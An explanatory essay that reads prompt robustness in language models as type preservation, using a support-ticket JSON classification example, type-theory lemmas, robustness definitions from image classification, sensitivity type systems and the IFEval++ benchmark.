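# Robustness as type preservation: whether a language model's output still meets its specification when the prompt changes

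## Prompts, specifications and types

A large language model is a computer program that takes text, called the prompt, as input and produces text as output. People use prompts to set tasks, such as summarising a letter, translating a sentence or sorting a complaint. A model may carry out a task under one wording of the prompt and fail under another. This is a problem for people who build software around a model, because the rest of the software depends on the output having a certain form or content, and they cannot foresee every wording, document or user message that will end up in the prompt.

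The term "type" is borrowed from programming languages. Here it means the set of outputs that meet some requirement. A model is robust in this sense if its output stays in that set when the prompt changes but the requirement does not. "Robustness as type preservation" is a way of reading existing work on prompt sensitivity, structured output and guarantees for language models, not the name of a research field.

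### From a context to a distribution over outputs

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software that runs the model picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a stop token or the output reaches a length limit.

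The context is everything the model has as input before it begins to answer. It usually holds more than the user's own sentence: an operator's instructions, worked examples, retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation all belong to it. Write c for the context and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of an output y. The probability of the whole output is then a product with one factor per token:

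p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model with fixed weights therefore assigns to each context a probability distribution over all possible outputs, and the user sees one draw from it. If the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same context should give the same output, though small numerical differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. If the software draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the same context can give different outputs. This variation, called sampling noise, occurs even when the prompt stays the same.

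The formula also shows why a small edit to the prompt can have a large effect on the output. The context c appears in every factor, so a change anywhere in it alters the input to every step. Each token also becomes part of the input for later tokens, so early differences carry forward. For example, a reworded request might make "Sure" slightly more likely than an opening brace as the first token. If the software picks "Sure", the model generates the rest of the output as a continuation of it.

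### Specifications, and a ticket to sort

A specification is a condition that an output either meets or fails, such as "at least 400 words" or "contains no customer's name". The specification's type, T, is the set of outputs that meet it. Given a context c, a model's output meets the specification with probability p(T | c), which is the sum of p(y | c) over all outputs y in T.

Suppose a company sorts its support tickets with this prompt:

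> Read the support ticket below and decide how urgent it is. Return only a JSON object with one field, urgency, whose value is low, medium or high.
>
> Ticket: Since this morning nobody in our office can log in, and payroll is due at noon.

JSON is a text format in which programs exchange data. An object in JSON is a list of named fields between braces, with the names in quotation marks. A second program takes the model's output, looks up the field "urgency" and puts the ticket in a queue. The company's own handbook rates an outage across a whole office as high. Three specifications are natural here, each stricter than the one before:

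- **T1**: the output is valid JSON.
- **T2**: the output is a JSON object with the single field "urgency", and its value is low, medium or high.
- **T3**: the output is in T2 and the label is the correct one for this ticket.

The types are nested. Every output in T3 is in T2, and every output in T2 is in T1, so p(T3 | c) ≤ p(T2 | c) ≤ p(T1 | c) for every context. Some possible outputs for the payroll ticket:

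| Output | T1: valid JSON | T2: allowed label | T3: correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"urgency": "high"}` | yes | yes | yes |
| `{"urgency": "low"}` | yes | yes | no |
| `{"urgency": "critical"}` | yes | no | no |
| `"high"` | yes | no | no |
| `Sure! {"urgency": "high"}` | no | no | no |

The last row shows that a type can exclude a reply that a member of staff would accept without a second look. A strict parser rejects that reply at the first letter. The fourth row is valid because JSON allows a bare string as a complete text, but it has no field for the queueing program to look up.

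Stability in one of these types is little evidence of stability in a narrower one. If rewording the prompt changes the output from "high" to "low", the output stays in T2 but is no longer in T3. A model that returned "low" for every ticket, however the prompt was worded, would be perfectly robust with respect to T2 but useless.

T3 also differs from T1 and T2 in that its members depend on the ticket. Type theorists call a type that varies with a value a dependent type. The entry *type theory* in nLab, an online encyclopaedia of mathematics, gives the days of the month as an example, because the allowed days depend on the month. The correct labels likewise depend on the ticket, so T3(ticket) is a more exact notation.

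### The typing judgment and the preservation theorem

In programming, a type classifies expressions by the kind of value they produce. The number 7 has type Int (for integer), and the text "hello" has type String. In many languages, an expression that adds a number to a text has no type, and a tool called a type checker rejects the expression before the program runs. According to nLab, a type can also be thought of as the collection of terms that satisfy some proposition, which is close to using the word for outputs that meet a specification.

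Whether an expression has a type depends on its surroundings. The expression x + 1 makes sense if x is a number and makes none if x is a text. Computer scientists write this dependence as a judgment:

Γ ⊢ e : T

The judgment Γ ⊢ e : T means "in context Γ, expression e has type T". Γ (gamma) is the typing context, a list of assumptions about variables, each of the form "x has type S". For example, x : Int ⊢ x + 1 : Int is true, but x : String ⊢ x + 1 : Int is false in a language that adds only numbers. Typing rules build larger judgments from smaller ones. For instance, if Γ ⊢ a : Int and Γ ⊢ b : Int, then Γ ⊢ a + b : Int.

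Type checking happens before the program runs, so it amounts to a prediction, and someone has to prove that the prediction comes true. The central result is the preservation theorem. Write e → e′ when one step of computation turns e into e′. Then:

If Γ ⊢ e : T and e → e′, then Γ ⊢ e′ : T.

For example, (1 + 2) + 4 becomes 3 + 4 and then 7, and all three expressions have type Int. A companion theorem, progress, guarantees that a well-typed expression without free variables is either a finished value or can take another step. Together, the two theorems establish type safety, which means that a well-typed program never gets stuck at a meaningless operation. This style of proof goes back to *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (Wright and Felleisen, 1994), which adapted a result called subject reduction from combinatory logic and applied it to languages with references and exceptions.

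The type preservation theorem covers changes to an expression during evaluation, so it doesn't directly apply to whether a model's output keeps its type when the prompt changes. The lecture notes *Theory of Types and Programming Languages Fall 2022* (2022) state the theorem with the same context Γ before and after evaluation, and only the expression changes, from e to e′. Rewording a prompt changes the context instead. The nearest counterpart to evaluation in a language model is generation, token by token under a fixed prompt. Constrained decoding, which rules out tokens that would break a format, works at that level.

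### What happens to a type when the context changes

Type theory does have results about changed contexts, and the proof of preservation relies on them. Software Foundations' *Properties of STLC*, a textbook chapter with machine-checked proofs, sets out the chain for a small language of functions. The difficult case is a function call. Take the function that maps x to x + x, and apply it to 5. One step of computation puts 5 in place of x and gives 5 + 5, so the proof needs a lemma that putting a value of the right type in place of a variable leaves the type of the whole alone. That substitution lemma in turn needs a further one, context invariance:

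If Γ ⊢ e : T, and Γ′ assigns the same types as Γ to every free variable of e, then Γ′ ⊢ e : T.

A variable appears free in an expression if the expression uses it without defining it. For example, in a context where x is an Int and y is a String, only x appears free in x + 1. The expression is still an Int if y changes type or is deleted, but it no longer type-checks if x becomes a String. Software Foundations calls the permitted changes "inessential changes" to the context, and they are the closest formal equivalent of a harmless change to a prompt.

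The lemma works because anyone can tell which changes are inessential. A short recursive procedure can list an expression's free variables from its text. The ticket task has a similar distinction in its meaning, since the reply should depend on the ticket, the list of labels and the request for JSON, but not on a greeting or a spare blank line. A language model has no such separation built in. The greeting is part of c, which enters every factor of the product above. The greeting may have almost no effect on the probabilities, but we need an experiment to find out.

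The structural rules describe particular ways to change a context. Slepak's *Substructural Types* gives three of them as lemmas about the standard typed language of functions: weakening adds an unused assumption, exchange reorders assumptions, and contraction merges two assumptions of the same type into one. Lecture slides for the course *Design Principles of Programming Languages* (2025) state the same rules and treat Γ as a list, which suits the comparison with prompts because a prompt is also a sequence. Substitution is usually proved as a separate lemma, but it belongs with these rules. In the table, Δ stands for the remaining assumptions, and e[v/x] is the expression e with v in place of x.

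| Rule | In type theory | Counterpart for the ticket prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | If Γ ⊢ e : T, then Γ, x : S ⊢ e : T for a new variable x | Adding a sentence with no bearing on the ticket leaves the reply in its type |
| Exchange | If Γ, x : S, y : R, Δ ⊢ e : T, then Γ, y : R, x : S, Δ ⊢ e : T | Moving the list of labels from before the ticket to after it leaves the reply in its type |
| Contraction | If Γ, x : S, y : S, Δ ⊢ e : T, then Γ, z : S, Δ ⊢ e[z/x, z/y] : T | Deleting one of two identical requests for JSON leaves the reply in its type |
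| Substitution | If Γ, x : S ⊢ e : T and Γ ⊢ v : S, then Γ ⊢ e[v/x] : T | Filling the ticket slot with another ticket leaves the reply in its type |

The middle column lists theorems about the standard typed languages, which are proved by going through the typing rules one at a time. The right-hand column lists the corresponding properties one might hope a language model has. A model has trained weights instead of typing rules, so this kind of proof is not available. Testing whether a model behaves as if exchange held means reordering parts of its prompt and checking the output. Order may matter, since *Turn* (2026), which presents a programming language for AI agents, cites an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that a model's recall of a piece of information depends on where that information appears in a long context.

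Not all formal languages obey the rules either. *The Next 700 Challenge Problems for Reasoning with Higher-Order Abstract Syntax Representations* (2015), a benchmark collection for proof software, says that whether a language has weakening or exchange must be checked "on a case-by-case basis". Some designers remove rules on purpose. Slepak calls a type system without weakening and contraction linear. Such a system requires a program to use every variable exactly once, which is useful when the variable is an open file that the program should close exactly once. An ordered type system also removes exchange, so variables must be used in the order they were introduced.

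Exchange has an exception that carries over quite directly to prompts. In languages with dependent types, the type of one assumption may mention an earlier assumption, as "d is a day of month m" mentions m. *Graded Modal Dependent Type Theory* (2020) therefore allows two neighbouring assumptions to swap places only if the type of the later one does not depend on the earlier one. Prompts often contain such dependences. For example, the ticket prompt includes the words "the support ticket below", which become wrong if someone moves the ticket to the top without editing them. If the output then changes, the person who edited the prompt is at least partly at fault.

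Linguistics also gives a reason to doubt contraction. *Logical Computational Linguistics* (2026), which treats grammar as a kind of logic, observes that adding or removing copies of words does not in general preserve grammaticality, so it works without unrestricted contraction and weakening. There are exceptions, such as lists joined by "and", which speakers can extend indefinitely with items of the same kind. The observation is about the grammar of sentences and does not directly show what a model does with a repeated instruction. But repetition is seldom neutral in human writing, where a request that appears twice may seem emphatic, and a model trained on that writing could plausibly learn to read it the same way.

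People take weakening for granted more often than any other rule, and it raises the deepest difficulty. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Everyday reasoning lacks this property. For example, a ticket that reads "the printer on the second floor is down" seems to call for the label "low". If the ticket also says "it prints the patient wristbands for the emergency ward", the correct label is "high".

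*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) builds this into a formal model of prompts. It treats a prompt as a finite set H of sentences that must hold, paired with a ranking ρ of possible situations by how well they fit what the writer presumably meant. Taking in the prompt means discarding the situations that violate H and keeping those with the lowest (best) rank among the rest. If every situation has the same rank, adding a sentence to H can only discard situations. Whatever held in all of them still holds in those that remain, so weakening is safe. If the ranks differ, the new sentence can discard all the formerly preferred situations, others take their place, and a conclusion that held before may fail. The paper also composes two prompts lexicographically, so that one ranking decides first and the other only breaks ties. Reversing the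 priority can therefore change the result. A trained network need not conform to this model of what prompts imply, but the model shows where the trouble with the first row of the table lies. Type theory defines "unused" in terms of symbols, whereas somebody has to judge from a sentence's meaning that it has "no bearing on the ticket" before a test of weakening can begin.

The substitution lemma has a condition that prompts often violate. Software Foundations proves the lemma for a closed value v, one with no free variables, so nothing inside v can interact with the definitions around it. A customer's ticket is not closed in this sense, because it is text just like the instructions, and a ticket that ends with "please answer in French" may change the language of the whole reply. Rewording a prompt is also a substitution, of one phrase for another with the same meaning. For T3 the rule needs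 a small correction, since a new ticket has its own correct label. The reply's type should then change from T3(old ticket) to T3(new ticket), just as substitution in a dependently typed language acts on both the type and the expression.

### Where the comparison is loose

The analogy with type theory is imperfect in several ways. In the judgment Γ ⊢ e : T, the type T is separate from the context Γ, whereas a prompt's request for a certain type of output is part of the context, along with the ticket and the greeting. An edit to the prompt can therefore change the type itself. If the company adds "critical" to its list of labels, then `{"urgency": "critical"}` becomes an acceptable reply, and a model that begins to use it has followed the instruction. A fair test should use only changes that leave the set of acceptable outputs the same.

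Writing the type into the prompt does not enforce it either. Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2023), in *Meta Prompting for AI Systems*, propose prompts that lay out the structure of a solution as fields with type-like labels, and they formalize the scheme so that composing two tasks corresponds to composing their prompts. They note that the formal guarantee covers equality between prompts, not what a model does with them. They write that a parser, a validator or a constrained decoder can enforce a type system but a text prompt alone cannot, so without one of these tools the type labels remain an informal specification in ordinary language. Languages that assign types to model calls try to add this enforcement. Paul (2025), in *Type-Driven Prompt Programming*, surveys 15 works in this direction and sketches a theory with probabilistic constraints, which he calls "not yet a full calculus".

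Enforcement also requires a check that a program can run. A parser can check T1, and a few more lines of code can check T2. Both checks run on the finished output, whereas a type checker runs before the program starts. But ordinary languages also leave some errors to run time. For example, many type checkers accept 3 ÷ 0 as a number, and it fails only when the computer evaluates it. T3 is harder to check because no program can read the correct label off the output. The company needs a person, a set of tickets that people have already labelled, or a second model, whose judgement may also shift with its prompt. Two experienced staff may disagree about whether a slow website is medium or high, and for that ticket it is unclear which label meets T3. Specifications such as "polite" or "faithful to the source document" are more like T3 than T1.

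An expression either has type Int or it does not, whereas a model under a given prompt meets a specification with some probability. Suppose the output is in T2 98 per cent of the time under one wording and 91 per cent under another. If the company samples one reply from each, both will most likely be in T2, and the difference will not show. With 20 replies from each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, as large as the difference itself; with 500 from each, it falls to about 1.4. Once the company knows the drop is real, it still has to decide whether 91 per cent counts as preserving the type, which depends on the definition of stability it adopts.

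## Definitions of stability under a changed prompt

A model's output might meet its specification 98 per cent of the time under one prompt and 91 per cent of the time under a reworded one. One definition of stability compares the 91 per cent with a fixed standard, another with the original 98 per cent, and a third with the rates under all the other wordings that might be used. A model can meet one definition but not another.

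Let p(c) be short for p(T | c), the probability that the model's output on context c lies in type T. Let B, the neighbourhood of the original context c₀, be the set of contexts, including c₀, over which someone claims the output is stable. For now, the contexts in B differ from c₀ only by specification-preserving changes, which leave the set of acceptable outputs unchanged.

### Worst case and average case

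Worst-case robustness is the lowest success probability in the neighbourhood, and average-case robustness is the mean:

worst case = min p(c), over all c in B

average case = Σ w(c) × p(c), over all c in B

The weight w(c) is the probability that context c comes up, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose the company tries four versions of its ticket prompt, and the output is in T2 (a JSON object with an allowed label) with these probabilities:

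| Version of the prompt | p(c) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 |
| With a greeting at the start | 0.90 |
| With the list of labels after the ticket | 0.92 |
| With the request for JSON in different words | 0.40 |

If the four versions are equally likely, average-case robustness is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 + 0.40) / 4 ≈ 0.79, and worst-case robustness is 0.40. Three versions do clearly better than this average, and one does much worse. The average also depends on the weights. If the fourth version makes up only 1 per cent of requests and the others 33 per cent each, the average rises to about 0.92, but the worst case is still 0.40.

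A high average limits how bad the worst case can be only when the neighbourhood contains few contexts. With k equally likely contexts and an average of A, the lowest p(c) is at least 1 − k(1 − A), because the other k − 1 contexts can each contribute at most 1 to the sum. If the average is 0.99, p(c) is at least 0.96 in each of four contexts, but with a hundred contexts the model could fail every time on one of them.

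The figure the company needs depends on what determines the prompt's wording. If the context varies from one request to the next, the average gives the share of replies that the queueing program can read. If a developer picks one wording and keeps it for a year, the share is one of the four numbers in the table, possibly 0.40. An attacker would choose the fourth version. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argue that worst-case definitions are too strong when there is no attacker, because a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable in practice. They instead require stability with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs that occur in the real world.

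In image classification, average and worst-case results can be far apart. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) tested small networks that classify pictures of clothing and traffic signs. When they altered the pictures at random within a small distance, 100 per cent of the altered pictures met one stability requirement and more than 98 per cent met another. They also used a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about every possible picture in the neighbourhood. For normally trained networks, at most 1.5 per cent of the test pictures passed. Random changes rarely produce the few inputs that break a requirement, so a good average in a large neighbourhood is weak evidence about the worst case.

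Security researchers often state the same quantities as failure rates. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines local vulnerability as the highest probability of an undesirable output in the neighbourhood of an input, and global vulnerability as an average over inputs and attacks. If the undesirable outputs are exactly those outside T, local vulnerability is 1 minus worst-case robustness, so the four ticket prompts have a local vulnerability of 0.60.

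### Staying in the type and staying the same

Output invariance instead requires that the output, or its distribution, stay the same or nearly the same when the prompt changes, whether or not it is correct. The model that answers "low" to every ticket is perfectly invariant, although it mislabels every ticket that deserves another label.

A model can also keep its type without being invariant. Suppose the company asks for a second field, "team". JSON attaches no meaning to the order of fields, so these two replies are equally good:

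- `{"urgency": "high", "team": "accounts"}`
- `{"team": "accounts", "urgency": "high"}`

A model that puts the urgency first under one wording and the team first under another changes its output but stays in the type.

Invariance does help if the original prompt already works. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV for short, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of outputs. T is one such set, so:

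p(c) ≥ p(c₀) − TV(c₀, c)

For example, if the output is in T 95 per cent of the time under c₀ and the distance is at most 0.03, then the output is in T at least 92 per cent of the time under c. The inequality holds for every type, including types nobody has written down. But a small change in p(c) does not imply a small distance. In the example with two fields, the distance can be 1, its maximum, while both prompts meet the specification every time, so invariance is a stricter requirement than the company needs.

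Maloyan proposes a measure of invariance for text generation. It starts from a reference answer y₁, …, yₙ, usually the model's own greedy answer to the original prompt. At each position t, it compares the next-token probabilities under the original prompt with those under the changed prompt, after the same first t − 1 tokens of the reference answer. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which with logarithms to base 2 is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no token:

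D(c₀, c) = (1/n) × Σ JS(pₜ(· | c₀), pₜ(· | c)), for t from 1 to n

The score for a prompt is 1 minus the largest D in its neighbourhood, and the overall score is the average over prompts.

Averaging over positions can hide a change in the one token that matters. Suppose a reply has eight tokens, and a rewording switches the label from "high" to "low" with certainty and changes nothing else. The divergence is 1 at one position and 0 at the other seven, so D is 1/8 and the score is 0.875, although every reply now has the wrong label. The score also depends on the reference answer, so Maloyan advises using one fixed procedure when comparing models.

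Classifier theory also distinguishes correct answers from unchanging ones. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) defines one property that requires all nearby inputs to belong to a class j fixed in advance, and another that requires only that they all belong to the same class. One can test the second property by checking each class in turn, which is easy with three labels but infeasible with free text. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a proof of stability does not establish correctness. If a model is confidently wrong about an input, the proof guarantees only that it will also be confidently wrong about nearby inputs. They therefore measure robust accuracy, the probability that a prediction is both correct and stable. For the ticket task, this corresponds to staying in T3, the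 type that requires the correct label.

### Properties of one run and of several

Type preservation and invariance also differ in the evidence needed to detect a violation. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by its traces, where a trace is the record of one execution. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. "The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, which can be checked one trace at a time.

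A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each treated as a set of traces. One example is noninterference, a security rule that commands from users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance see. A single trace cannot show a violation, because it does not include what the system would have done without those commands.

A run of a language model consists of a context c and an output y. The requirement that y lies in T is a trace property, and it remains one if T depends on the ticket, because the ticket is part of the run. One bad reply refutes the claim that the model always meets this requirement. The requirement that every wording gives the same output concerns pairs of runs. Neither "high" nor "low" violates it alone, but the two together do if they answer two wordings of the same request. Clarkson and Schneider use the term 2-safety for requirements that can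 be refuted with at most two finite traces.

The company can therefore check the type of each live reply before passing it on, if it has a program to do so. To check invariance, it would have to run the model again on a reworded prompt. Verification tools similarly join two copies of a program, each with its own input, and treat them as one larger program. A property of pairs of runs of the original program then becomes a property of single runs of the larger one. Mangal and colleagues apply this method, called self-composition, to a neural network, using two side-by-side copies to turn the inputs x and x′ into the outputs f(x) and f(x′).

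When replies are sampled at random, one bad reply cannot refute a requirement that at least 90 per cent of them lie in T. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar case, a limit on a service's mean response time over all executions. Some slow responses are acceptable if enough others are quick, so the limit is a hyperproperty. No finite set of observations can refute it, because enough quick responses might still follow. The same applies to average-case and worst-case robustness when p(c) is a probability. A finite sample of replies can make a claimed rate more or less credible but cannot prove or refute it. Each reply can still be checked on its own, whereas estimating invariance requires comparing replies with one another.

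Restricting a system's choices can break a hyperproperty, even if each remaining trace is acceptable on its own. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for choosing among them. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Restricting the system to always output the secret bit only removes possibilities, but the output then reveals the secret.

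Greedy decoding can have a similar effect. Suppose the model gives "medium" a probability of 0.51 and "high" a probability of 0.49 under one wording, and the reverse under another. With random sampling, the two wordings produce nearly the same distribution of replies, with a total variation distance of only 0.02. With greedy decoding, the reply is always "medium" under the first wording and always "high" under the second. Both replies are in T2, but at most one is correct.

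### Four definitions from image classification

Casadio and colleagues compare four definitions that researchers use for image classifiers. A network f turns a picture x, which is a list of pixel values, into a score for each class. Let x̂ be the original picture, y its correct class and ε the largest distance allowed between x and x̂. Each definition sets a requirement for every x within distance ε of x̂:

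| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness, CR(ε) | The class with the highest score in f(x) is y |
| Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η) | The score of class y in f(x) is greater than η |
| Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ) | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L) | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L × \|x − x̂\| |

Classification robustness (CR) and strong classification robustness (SCR) refer to the correct class, so they are forms of type preservation. Standard robustness (SR) and Lipschitz robustness (LR) compare two outputs, so they are forms of invariance.

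LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, εL), because the input moves by at most ε. The converse fails because LR allows almost no change in the output when x is very close to x̂, while SR still allows a change of up to εL. If the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, SCR(ε, η) implies CR(ε), because no other class can match one that has more than half of the probability. The implication fails with η = 0.4, since the correct class could have probability 0.42 and a wrong one 0.45.

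Neither CR nor SR implies the other, as Casadio and colleagues show with handwritten digits. In one example, the network classifies a picture as a 7 with probability 0.85. If a small alteration lowers this to 0.83, the output barely moves and the class stays the same. If the alteration lowers it to 0.45, the output moves a lot and the class becomes 9. The two definitions agree in both cases. They disagree when the picture starts as a 7 with probability 0.51, because a rise to 0.91 keeps the class but violates SR for any small δ, and a fall to 0.49 satisfies SR but changes the class.

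The gap between the two most probable classes explains the difference. If each probability changes by at most δ, the order can flip only if the gap is 2δ or less. With two classes, the gap is 0.70 for the first picture and 0.02 for the second. Brau and colleagues base a guarantee on this idea. If the scores have a known Lipschitz constant L, the class cannot change within a Euclidean distance equal to the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2.

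Experiments by Casadio and colleagues show that an invariance guarantee may give little assurance about the class. They trained networks with a penalty for violating LR and ran the verifier on 200 test pictures from each dataset. SR held for 100 per cent of the clothing pictures and 97 per cent of the traffic signs, but CR held for only 34 and 4.5 per cent respectively, and LR held for none. SR and CR differed partly because SR allowed scores between −100 and 100 to move by as much as 10, which may be enough to change the class.

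Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding CR and SCR where possible. A small alteration to a picture near the border between two classes may be enough that its class should change, so requiring the class to stay fixed can be inconsistent. The company can't easily follow this advice, because its queueing program reads a single label and isn't affected by a shift in probability that doesn't change the label. The objection does apply to borderline tickets, on which experienced staff disagree.

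The definitions apply to text generation if p(c) replaces the network's scores. SCR becomes p(c) > η for every c in B, so worst-case robustness is greater than η. SR becomes |p(c) − p(c₀)| ≤ δ, which limits how far the success rate can move from its value under the original prompt. The drop from 98 to 91 per cent passes SCR with η = 0.90 but fails SR with δ = 0.05. A model that meets the specification 30 per cent of the time under every wording passes SR even with δ = 0, but fails SCR for any η a company would accept.

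The value η = 0.5 matters for a classifier that returns its top class, or for a company that takes a majority vote over many replies. It has no special role if the company samples only one reply, because that reply could still have a 49 per cent chance of failing. A classifier gives all its scores in one pass, but for a language model p(c) is a sum over an enormous number of possible outputs, so one can usually only estimate it from samples.

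LR changes the most, because prompts are discrete. If the distance between two prompts is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, two different prompts are at least one edit apart. SR(ε, δ) therefore implies LR(ε, δ), which was not true for pictures. Every language model satisfies LR with L = 1, because two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so LR is informative only with a smaller L. With L = 0.02, for example, one edit would change the success rate by at most 2 percentage points.

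### Which prompts count as near

Adding contexts to the neighbourhood B can lower worst-case robustness but never raise it, so a worst-case figure means little unless B is described. For images, researchers usually define B as all inputs within some distance of the original. Maloyan names three distances for text. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Semantic distance is the difference in meaning between two texts, usually measured by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

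Here are the first two distances, counted in characters, for three changes to the ticket prompt:

| Change | Hamming | Edit distance | Same correct reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can now log in" becomes "We can not log in" | 1 | 1 | No |
| A space appears before "We can now log in" | Undefined | 1 | Yes |
| "Return only a JSON object" becomes "Answer in JSON and add nothing else" | Undefined | At least 10 | Yes |

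The neighbourhood of all prompts within one edit includes the change from "now" to "not", which makes the prompt describe an outage instead of a solved problem, but excludes the new request for JSON, which leaves the task unchanged. Hamming distance also does not apply to sequences of different lengths. Padding the shorter text gets around this, but one extra space at the start then shifts every later character and can make almost all positions differ.

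Embedding distance should work better for the reworded request. But "We can now log in" and "We can not log in" share their topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be close too. The embedding also comes from another trained model, whose mistakes become part of the definition of robustness. A distance of 0.1 between two embeddings is also hard to interpret. Casadio and colleagues raise a similar problem with LR for pictures, where the distance between two pictures and the distance between two outputs can each be interpreted, but the ratio of those distances hardly can.

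Whether a change belongs in B depends on the type as well as the text, so no distance that depends only on the two prompts can separate harmless changes from harmful ones for every specification. For example, changing "now" to "not" preserves T2, because the same three labels are still allowed, but it does not preserve T3, because the correct label changes.

Neighbourhoods based on distance are also very large. With a 60-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 6 million ways to replace one token and about 18 trillion ways to replace two. Most of the resulting prompts are nonsense, and there are too many to test them all.

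The alternative is to define B by a list of changes that a person has judged to preserve the specification, such as adding a greeting or reordering the instructions. Image researchers do this when they train a network on altered copies of its pictures. According to Casadio and colleagues, the method suits any transformation that leaves the label unchanged, such as rotating or shifting a picture. The drawback is that the worst case then covers only the changes on the list. Changes that alter the correct reply need a type T(c) that depends on the context.

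### A type system that bounds change

In some programming languages, a type proves that the output is stable when the input changes. *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) presents such a language, designed to protect privacy. Adding or removing one person's record should change statistics about a database very little, so that a modest amount of random noise can hide the difference. For example, the number of patients over 40 changes by at most 1.

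Their language gives every type a distance between its values. A function f is c-sensitive if it magnifies distances by a factor of at most c:

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y), for all x and y

On the real numbers, x/2 and |x| are 1-sensitive and 2x is 2-sensitive. The function x² is not c-sensitive for any c, because its slope is unbounded. The condition is Lipschitz robustness without a limit on how far apart x and y may be.

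The typing context records a sensitivity for each variable. An assumption x :ᵣ S means that x has type S and that the result may change by up to r times the change in x. The metric preservation theorem guarantees that well-typed programs keep to these limits. If each variable xᵢ changes by sᵢ, the result changes by at most the sum of all rᵢ × sᵢ. For example:

x :₂ ℝ, y :₁ ℝ ⊢ x + x + y : ℝ

If x changes by 0.5 and y by 1, the result changes by at most 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.

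Here the expression stays the same and the values of its variables change, which is much closer to changing a prompt than the ordinary preservation theorem, where the expression itself changes. The type checker computes the bound from the program's text by adding up the uses of each variable. The variable x has sensitivity 2 because it occurs twice. Repeating a variable therefore raises its sensitivity, which ordinary typed languages do not track.

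*From Identity to Difference* describes the original language, Fuzz, as designed so that well-typed programs correspond to Lipschitz functions. Later languages extend this idea. *Bunched Fuzz* (2022) adds more distances for vectors and supports reasoning about randomized programs. Plurimetric Fuzz, by Sannier and Baillot, has both ordinary type preservation and a proof that its sensitivity bounds are correct.

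Sensitivity is hard to bound for decisions, even in these languages. Reed and Pierce put "true" and "false" at an infinite distance from each other. An arbitrarily small change in a number can flip the answer to whether it is greater than zero, so that test has no finite sensitivity. Greedy decoding makes this kind of decision at every token. A useful bound for a language model would have to apply to the probabilities of its outputs, not the chosen output. Reed and Pierce do something similar for privacy, using a distance between random computations.

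The larger obstacle is the structure of the model. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a bound for the whole network, but Brau and colleagues note that this bound is typically far too pessimistic. Standard attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different tokens, have no finite constant. An attention layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the weights depend on products of those inputs, so the effect of a small change can grow without limit as the inputs grow. Researchers have built variants of attention with finite constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with guarantees over distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, an older design for images.

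Real prompts use a finite set of token vectors, so a finite bound may exist for prompts of limited length. But a bound built up layer by layer could easily be weaker than L = 1 per edit, which holds for every model. Even a tight bound would guarantee only that the output stays close to what it was. For example, a program that answers "low" to every ticket has a sensitivity of 0, even though some of its answers may be wrong.

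## Measuring stability across versions of a prompt

The bounds that anyone can derive from a language model's weights are too weak to be useful, so finding out whether its output keeps its type means running the model and counting. A measurement usually has five steps:

1. Write several versions of the same prompt.
2. Check that each version still allows the same outputs as the original.
3. Run the model on every version, once or many times.
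4. Score each output as meeting the specification or missing it.
5. Combine the scores into one figure.

A mistake at any step can look like instability in the model. For example, a new version of the prompt may have changed the task, or the scoring program may have rejected a good answer.

### Writing the versions and checking them

IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts, each with one or more requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or no commas. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, extended it into IFEval++ by using a language model to write nine more versions of every prompt, three of each kind in the table below. They call the ten versions of a prompt "cousin prompts". One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep.

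| Kind of version | Example | Requirement that the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Asks in other words for a blog-style article of at least 400 words | At least 400 words |
| Distractor | Adds a request for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
| Reconfiguration | Asks for around 450 words instead | Around 450 words |

Only rephrasing clearly preserves the specification. A distractor adds another demand, but the program doesn't check it, so the type under test stays the same. Reconfiguration changes the type, so a model that kept producing the same 700-word post would meet the original requirement but fail the new one. For requirements with no number to adjust, such as an answer in JSON, Dong and colleagues keep the requirement and change the task.

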